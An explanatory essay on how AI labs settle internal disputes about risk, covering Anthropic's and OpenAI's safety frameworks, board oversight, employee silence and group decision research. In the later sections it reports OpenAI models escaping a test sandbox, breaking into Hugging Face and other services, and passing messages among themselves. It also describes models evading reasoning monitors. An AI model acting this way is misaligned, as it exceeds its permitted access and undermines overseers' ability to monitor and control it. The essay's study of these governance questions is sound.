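# How AI labs handle internal disagreement about risk

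## What do people in an AI lab disagree about when they disagree about risk?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Staff train a model on very large amounts of data, train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, and test it, partly for abilities that could cause serious harm. The company then releases the model, keeps it for internal use or holds it back, and starts work on a stronger one. At several points in this cycle, someone has to judge whether it is safe to continue, and colleagues often disagree.

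Some researchers and engineers make models more capable by finding better training methods and running them on more chips. Safety researchers work on alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend), tests for dangerous abilities, and ways to monitor a model in use. Security staff guard the trained model against theft; Anthropic, for instance, has separate teams for security and for alignment and safety. Policy staff deal with governments and help write the safety framework, the lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Product staff turn models into products people pay for, and they have launch dates to meet. Executives make most of the large decisions, and a board of directors oversees the executives.

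When people in an AI lab disagree about risk, they may be disputing what a model will do, what a test result shows, how much risk is acceptable, what rivals would do if the lab stopped, how much staff time and computing power safety work gets, or who has the right to decide. It helps to know which, because evidence that would settle one of these disputes can have no effect on another.

### Forecasts and test results

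A staff survey at Anthropic produced a dispute over a forecast and then one over a result. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the ceiling on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely".

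That is a disagreement about a forecast, between colleagues at the same company looking at the same model. In principle it is the easiest kind to settle, because three months later everyone can check what happened, but the lab needs the answer now to know which precautions to take.

Anthropic went back to the five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or, on reflection, thought less of the model's chances. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, therefore argued in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey could not support a conclusion of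 "very low" risk. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher. (Anthropic's policy of July 2026 does count a doubling in the pace of AI progress as crossing the threshold if automation is the likely cause.) METR's original review (2026) had also found that Anthropic wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not think Anthropic had shown it to be true. It relied instead on its own tests, and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

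The consequences of a test result can also influence how people interpret it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that one justification for rewriting the policy was that these consequences gave the company a reason not to declare thresholds reached. Such an incentive can affect how people interpret an ambiguous result even when everyone acts in good faith.

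### How much risk, and compared with what

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed the warning. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believed that Anthropic was "trying its best". The two agreed that the danger was grave but disagreed about whether a company can responsibly keep building AI under those odds. Testing a model will not resolve that disagreement, because it is about how much risk is acceptable.

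Part of the disagreement is about what rivals would do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that America could not pause, "because the Chinese won't pause". Two people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether to pause because only one of them believes this.

Suppose two colleagues, Ruth and Daniel, agree that their lab's new model carries a 1% chance of disaster. Ruth opposes releasing it because she compares release with a world that has no such model, where the risk is 0%. Daniel thinks that if the lab holds back, a rival will release a model with a 2% chance of disaster instead, so he supports release as a way to lower the risk to 1%. They disagree only about what to compare the release with.

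A third possibility is that the rival releases its model whatever the lab does. If the lab releases its model too and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a disaster is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%.

| What the rival does | Risk if the lab releases | Risk if the lab holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Releases nothing | 1% | 0% |
| Releases only if the lab holds back | 1% | 2% |
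| Releases either way | about 3% | 2% |

Daniel's argument works only in the middle row, because it requires the lab's release to keep the rival's more dangerous model out of use. With these numbers, release lowers the total risk only if it cuts the probability of the rival's release by more than about 50 percentage points. Suppose the rival would release with 90% probability if the lab held back and 60% if the lab released. The total risk is then 1.8% if the lab holds back and about 2.2% if it releases, so Daniel would be wrong to favor release even though the rival's model is more dangerous.

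More tests of the lab's own model would do little to resolve the disagreement. If a result raised its risk from 1% to 1.5%, Daniel would still favour release, given his assumptions, and Ruth was already against it. Evidence about the alternative could change Ruth's mind, for example if it showed that a rival had an equally capable model ready with weaker safeguards and that customers had switched to the rival during an earlier delay. Daniel should change his mind if the rival is going to release regardless, if independent testers put the rival's risk below 1%, or if the rival would match a pause and let outsiders verify it. Ruth might also drop her objection if the lab's own risk figure fell far enough, but that depends on how much risk she will accept for the model's benefits, which the example doesn't specify.

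Anthropic has moved from something like Ruth's comparison to something like Daniel's. Its earlier policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In the current version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that what matters is the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with Time magazine. In remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, he said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges in the policy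 that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so its argument depends on a forecast about other companies.

Every lab can also make this argument at the same time. If two labs each believe that their own model carries a 1% risk and their rival's carries 2%, both go ahead in order to make the world safer, and the world ends up with both models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry as being in this position, where everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone expects to lose.

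### Resources and the right to decide

A lab has a limited number of researchers and chips, so work on one project delays work on others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more focus, but that it gives this low priority because automated AI research and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

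People can disagree about whether that counts as putting safety first. Pachocki thinks progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in general. The main example is reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps. The advance that made them more capable also gave researchers a record of the model's reasoning to monitor. On this view, time spent on capability is partly time spent on safety. A critic can reply that the same work also speeds the arrival of systems nobody yet knows how to align. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, takes from the essay the point that developers can steer progress, and have so far steered it largely towards AI that improves itself. Counting staff hours would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides would classify the same hours differently.

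The last kind of dispute concerns decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to make a given decision rather than just give an opinion on it. When Anthropic replaced its old policy in February 2026, people who had followed the company argued over whether the old policy had bound it to pause or had always left that decision to its leaders.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, took the second view. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that people had easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for it. In the comments, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind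 the company. Another participant maintained that the text had set out the conditions for a pause perfectly clearly, and that whether the text could be changed was a separate matter. The critic disagreed, arguing that if leaders could rewrite a commitment whenever they liked, the condition that counted was "whether Anthropic leadership actually thinks it's a good idea to pause".

The critic seems right about where the authority lay. It is harder to say whether Anthropic misled people about it, since that depends on private conversations, and Karnofsky was surprised at how few specifics anyone had offered about who promised what to whom.

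### Alarm at the top

Disagreement about risk does not always divide safety staff from management. Pachocki, who wrote an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, is the company's chief scientist and one of its most senior people, and his subject is how to scale AI. Based on internal results, he expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

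Part of the reason is technical. OpenAI has mainly counted on reading its models' written reasoning to check on them, but Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

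Pachocki sees merit in both sides of Ruth and Daniel's argument. He thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure its infrastructure against dangerous AI. He wants compulsory safety bars for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own where necessary. Yet he keeps OpenAI's research directed at self-improving AI because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier, while stressing that a great acceleration may not be the right choice for the field as a whole.

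Like Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a need for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The company had also paused some of its own training that summer. Critics doubt that such statements mean much. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made the familiar point in Axios that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His current example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, a measure close to the one its chief scientist was asking for.

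### Voice, exit and silence

Someone who has lost one of these arguments, or expects to, has to decide what to do next. The usual terms for the options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about how people respond when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change the organisation by objecting from within. Voice carries more information because a complaint comes with reasons, while a departure on its own shows only that something is wrong.

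Hirschman argued that the easier it is to leave, the less people bother to object. In his example, when a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, and they are the ones who could have told the school exactly what had gone wrong. People who feel loyal to an organisation put off leaving and are readier to try to repair it. A lab could easily lose its critics as the school did. If the researchers most worried about risk can readily find work elsewhere, they may leave early, and the colleagues who remain will on average be less worried.

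Exit can sometimes prompt voice instead of replacing it. In 1989, the flood of people leaving East Germany led others who wanted to stay to protest in the streets, and Hirschman later accepted that exit had set off voice there. Coxon's departure prompted Hubinger, who stayed, to speak publicly, which looks like a small example of the same effect. Hirschman also at first treated voice as typically taking a lot of time and effort, and exit as taking little of either, but he argued in a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, that the effort of voice can sometimes become a benefit.

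Silence means withholding a concern that one could state. Hirschman built the theory largely around customers, who have little to fear from a shop when they complain. An employee's manager has power over the employee and may see an objection as disloyalty, so loyalty at work can produce silence where Hirschman expected voice. Silence is also hard to detect because it looks like agreement from outside. METR pointed out a mild version of this problem in Anthropic's survey. Anthropic had sent follow-up messages only to the employees whose answers implied higher risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it had seen only Anthropic's summaries of those exchanges.

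## How does a lab decide whether to train or release a model, and where can an objection stop it?

A correct objection to a release can still change nothing if it reaches only people who give advice. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, staff test a model and write up the results, others comment on them, and the chief executive has the largest say in what happens next. The two companies differ more in who can overrule the chief executive.

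### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It sets two thresholds for each, based on the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to such harm much easier, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level opens up a new route to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

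Suppose Ruth, who opposed the release in the earlier example, works at OpenAI and tests a new model's hacking skills. She and her colleagues start with automated tests. OpenAI has decided in advance what score on each test suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. They put the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them. If Ruth thinks the tests understate what the model can do, the report is her first chance to say so in writing.

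The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the staff committee that reviews risk evidence. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts. It doesn't have to follow the scores, because OpenAI treats them as one input to an overall judgement. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the remaining risk, and the group judges whether the protections are good enough.

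All of this review is advisory, meaning that the decision-maker may reject its conclusion. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decisions and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also go ahead without hearing from the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

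Ruth's objection could also fail to get from the group to leadership. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so leadership could receive a recommendation to release even if most members sided with Ruth. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but it does not promise to record who disagreed or why. An employee who thinks colleagues have broken the framework, or has concerns about how they apply it, can raise this under a separate policy.

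The group does have some authority. It approves the harm scenarios behind the tests, and it makes the final decision when people are unsure whether the framework covers a model. That decision could matter a lot, because a model outside the framework goes through none of these steps. Outsiders know little about the group's members, though. In April 2025, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that OpenAI had not identified them in the framework. A spokesperson said only that the group had worked for two months under Agarwal, a staff member who was deciding which protections were necessary. Outsiders could not tell how many of the other members also had products to launch.

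### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit still controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and let it go ahead after OpenAI agreed to conditions.

The strongest safety condition in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, written six months earlier, the committee could review decisions, but only the full board could reverse them.

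So Ruth could lose at every earlier step and still win here, provided the committee hears about her objection. The committee has four members, according to Fortune (2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as the directors, and the committee can demand reports from leadership. The memorandum doesn't set up a way for dissenting employees to bring their objections to the committee.

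The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on questions of safety and security, and to ignore the financial interests of stockholders. Someone who asks the board for a delay should therefore not have to show that it is worth the lost revenue. This requirement applies to the board and the committee, but the chief executive hears the argument first.

Kolter testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, finds this testimony encouraging but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. Without those details, it is hard to say whether the committee was acting on staff objections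 or had spotted the problems itself. The lack of pushback could mean that people respected the committee or that the delays were short.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI closely. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. Independence is another problem. Chief executive Sam Altman sat on the committee until 2024, and as of September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had to have at least two such directors within a year of the restructuring.

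OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has announced that Paul Christiano is joining its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he can judge technical evidence without relying on executives to explain it. Board chair Bret Taylor expects the appointment to strengthen the committee's work.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a model during training. The memorandum explicitly mentions halting releases. It also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and describes the committee's remit as covering both development and deployment. This suggests the committee could also stop a training run. The contract that defines the right is not public, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the wording.

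### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Since publishing the first version of its safety framework in 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees how the company carries it out. Under the October 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. If they chose to release it, they first had to share the decision and the internal feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An employee's objection could therefore reach people above the chief executive, but because the release did not need their approval, they would have had to step in to stop it.

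The trust is Anthropic's main protection against pressure from investors. It began in 2023 with five trustees from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, who have no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust was to elect a majority of Anthropic's board within four years. The trustees choose their own successors. However, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

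A trustee who agreed with a dissenting researcher would have fewer options than Kolter. OpenAI's committee can halt a particular release. Anthropic's trust mainly influences who sits on the board, and replacing directors is a slow way to affect a decision that executives may make within weeks. The trust could do more through the directors it has already elected, but they don't take orders from it.

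In version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. These changes give the trustees better information, which they would need to challenge the chief executive on a technical question, but they still cannot block a release themselves.

Version 3.0 made the larger change in February 2026 by dropping the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, which Anthropic replaced with a more flexible set of responses.

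This change gave objectors more to prove. Under the old policy, if a researcher showed that a model had crossed a threshold and that the protections were inadequate, Anthropic had to stop unless its leaders rewrote the policy. Under the new one, the researcher must also persuade executives that stopping is wise given what other companies are doing. But colleagues may accept the researcher's finding more easily, because the incentive GovAI described against declaring thresholds reached should now be weaker.

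| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes up the evidence | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Staff, in a Risk Report |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and outside reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 rules) |
| Who can overrule them | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board, part of which the trust elects |
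| What happens to dissent | No duty to record it | Internal feedback went to the board and the trust (2024 rules) |

Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council were to approve its response to a dangerous capability, but the framework did not specify which of them made the final decision. It is therefore difficult to say where an objection could stop a model there, because a researcher who convinced one council might find that the decision belonged to another.

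### How the people bound by a framework can change it

At OpenAI, a change to the *Preparedness Framework* goes through the same steps as a release. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The chief executive can therefore change the rules they are bound by, unless the board chooses to intervene. The California memorandum requires the nonprofit to warn the attorney general before any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, but not before a change to the thresholds.

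Both companies have good reasons to want frameworks they can revise, because the tests are new and some turn out to be badly designed. OpenAI used to check a safeguard by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. In its 2025 revision, it called that approach "flawed" and switched to assessing each safeguard directly. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no part in its work.

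Some of the other changes in that revision are easier to question. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, saying that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It also gave safety drills lower priority, preferring to have testers attack its systems continuously. Both decisions may well have been sensible, but an employee who had relied on either commitment in an internal argument lost it through a process that the other side controlled.

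The other reason for flexibility is competition, which is the basis of Anthropic's case for its new policy. Semafor reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. OpenAI has written a version of this argument into its framework. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. Ruth could accept that a rival had behaved badly and still object that OpenAI had failed to meet one of these three conditions.

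Laws have begun to make some of these promises harder to drop. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking it. The company's lawyers oversee changes to the framework. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days.

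Not For Private Gain argues that the new document is weaker than the old one, particularly because it leaves out the commitment to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) replies in effect that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for handling the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Both points can be true, in which case an employee who wants OpenAI to stop training a model has to rely mostly on a promise the company made to itself.

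### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI soon had to decide what that promise meant. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, a group of its models escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also got into four other services.

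Not For Private Gain has compiled earlier signs of trouble from OpenAI's disclosures. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

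These decisions were about whether to continue a test, not whether to release a model, and the formal procedure, with its two reports and its committee, was of little use for that. The system that monitors models' reasoning could have raised an alarm, but OpenAI had not been running it on these evaluations.

Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored these activities one at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Forlini says this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

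A second problem arrived during the same weeks. OpenAI was testing a new model called Astra, which had played no part in the attack. Forlini reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's own statements were more cautious at that point:

- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before.
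- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that Astra "may" meet the threshold.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra did meet it, after the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and described it, in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), as its first to reach that level.

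So the report was correct in the end, although it was ahead of the company's own finding by two weeks.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August.

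OpenAI can argue that this was what the rule required. It had specified stricter controls by the time it confirmed the rating, and work that met them could go ahead. The drawbacks it accepted to do this included delays to research and extra monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also reported that Astra, unlike its predecessor, did not try to break into surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident.

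The critics' best point is that OpenAI wrote the standard for Astra while the model was on hold and the company wanted to continue. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but as Not For Private Gain observes, it never did. An employee who thought the new controls were too weak therefore had no earlier written standard to compare them with. OpenAI has since said that it will revise the framework.

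It is not publicly known who decided on the pause, and OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout. The framework gave the decision to Altman or someone he had designated, but the posts mention neither a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group nor any action by the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

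There is even less information about dissent. One employee acknowledged that related incidents had "been happening for a while", so some people knew there was a problem, but this doesn't show that anyone asked to stop. A few days before the attack, OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced plans to leave. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). None of this shows whether a safety researcher argued for a longer pause and was overruled.

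OpenAI's new rule about alarms may be the most important change for future dissenters. When the company's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the tests continued because nobody had concluded that they needed to stop. Under the new rule, once an alarm is raised, a worried engineer no longer has to convince colleagues that a test should stop before it is paused. How well this works will depend on whether the monitors catch the problem and on who may restart the run afterwards, which OpenAI has not specified.

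## Why do groups miss a warning that one member holds, and what helps them hear it?

An automatic alarm covers only the dangers a lab has thought to monitor. Other warnings begin when one employee notices something odd. That employee may keep quiet, or everyone may speak freely and still decide without considering the fact that mattered. Before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, some engineers had worries that did not change the decisions. Psychologists and management researchers have studied both problems, though mostly in hospitals, factories and university laboratories.

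### Why people keep quiet

Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight hospital units and found that detected drug errors were more common where nurses thought more highly of their manager and their unit. She had expected better-led units to make fewer errors. Her explanation was that the number of detected errors depends on how willing people are to report mistakes as well as on how many they make. She thought that where mistakes have serious consequences, willingness to report might matter more.

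In the strict units, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old" after making a mistake. In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, and nobody can count the errors that went undetected, so some of the well-led units may really have made more errors. But the study is a good reason to distrust a low count of reported errors. If staff at an AI lab report few safety problems, they may have learned not to mention them, though the lab may also have few problems.

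Edmondson called the difference between the units psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. She measured it in a larger study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), which surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Members rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also rated how much their team did things like seek feedback and look for better ways to work, which she called learning behaviour. Managers outside each team separately rated its learning and performance.

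Psychological safety and learning behaviour had a correlation of 0.80 when team members rated both, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of that may come from contented teams rating everything highly. The outside managers' ratings of learning are a better check, and psychological safety still had a strong correlation with those, at 0.60. Teams that reported more learning behaviour also did better work, according to the managers who received it (a correlation of 0.52).

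These are correlations from a survey, so they can't show that making a team safer would make it learn more. Success may also make people feel safe. Teams with supportive leaders scored higher on psychological safety (a correlation of 0.63), but Edmondson did not test whether changing a leader's behaviour would raise it.

In Edmondson's study, colleagues on the same team tended to agree about how safe it was to speak up, but teams within the company differed a good deal. A lab with a reassuring company-wide average could therefore still have a team where nobody dares to object. Edmondson also distinguishes psychological safety from closeness, because members of a close-knit group can be less willing to challenge one another. Employees who like their colleagues and share the lab's mission may find it particularly awkward to say that a colleague's model is dangerous.

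Fear only partly explains why people stay silent. Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational silence* (2000) offers a theory of how withholding concerns becomes normal across an organisation. In *Sounds of Silence*, a summary for a general audience from NYU Stern, they write that employees tend to expect speaking up both to have bad consequences for them and to make no difference. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In their own interviews with working MBA students, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern.

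That last figure is less alarming than it sounds. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* describes what appears to be the published version of the interviews, which had 40 participants, and most people who have worked for a few years can remember keeping a concern to themselves at least once. The belief that speaking up makes no difference matters more here, because protection against retaliation doesn't change it. An OpenAI researcher who knows that leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice could stay silent without fearing retaliation.

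Many employees also follow rules about speaking up that nobody has ever told them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, investigated these rules in four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation and then using surveys to see how widely people held them. They identified five beliefs:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things, so criticism of a plan is criticism of the boss.
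- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will harm your career.

These beliefs may not feel like fear to the people who hold them. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". A manager's promise not to punish anyone therefore addresses only some of the reasons for silence.

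The belief that a concern needs solid data may do the most damage in an AI lab, where an early warning is often something nobody can explain yet. Anyone who held that belief would have waited before mentioning the puzzling messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May 2026. Similarly, an employee who thinks it improper to go over the boss's head may never use even a well-designed channel to the board.

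### How a group can miss what its members know

Suppose three colleagues, Ruth, Daniel and Priya, review a model before release. All three know that it scored below the danger threshold on automated hacking tests, and that outside testers spent two weeks on it without finding anything serious. Ruth also knows that the model's score was still rising when the test reached its time limit. Daniel knows that customers will get a version with more tools than the testers had. Priya knows that the monitoring system missed several attacks in a rehearsal.

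Suppose each reviewer starts by thinking the release is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each reassuring fact triples the odds that it is safe, each worrying fact divides them by three, and the facts are independent. Each reviewer has two reassuring facts and one worrying one, which gives odds of 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of safety. With all five facts, the odds are 3 × 3 ÷ 27, or 3 to 1 against.

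| What the reviewers do | Facts they use | Chance that the release is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Each thinks alone | 2 reassuring, 1 worrying | 75% |
| They pool their facts | 2 reassuring, 3 worrying | 25% |
| They exchange only estimates and treat them as independent | the 2 reassuring facts, counted three times, and 3 worrying | about 96% |

This is a hidden profile, a problem whose right answer becomes clear only when group members pool facts that each holds alone. The reviewers would vote unanimously to approve the release. Exchanging estimates would make them more confident in the wrong answer, because each would treat the others' 75% estimates as new evidence, though those estimates rest largely on the same two facts. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom example in which three people know the same two incriminating facts and each also knows a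 different exonerating one.

Nobody in the example is afraid to speak, so psychological safety alone would not solve the problem. If asked, each reviewer would honestly say that the model looked fairly safe. Surveys of staff opinion have the same weakness if they collect verdicts without reasons. If 16 employees all tick "unlikely" because they have seen the same test results, their 16 answers may contain little more evidence than one.

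Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, ran the classic experiment on why groups miss what one member knows. They asked 228 students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while each of the others had four of each. In some groups, every student got all the information. In the rest, each student read about all four of the best candidate's weaknesses but only two of the eight strengths, though the four students together had all eight.

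Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose the best candidate. Only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information did so, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that their colleagues might know different things. Where the information favoured one particular wrong candidate, discussion raised the share of students who preferred that candidate from 61% to 75%. The seven groups with divided information that chose the best candidate each had at least two members who already favoured that candidate when the discussion began.

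Part of the reason is probability. If each of the three reviewers has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all three know will come up 87.5% of the time and a fact only one knows will come up 50% of the time. All three worrying facts will come up in only one meeting out of eight. An unwelcome fact is probably even less likely to come up, since Stasser and Titus argue that people tend to mention whatever supports the choice they already prefer.

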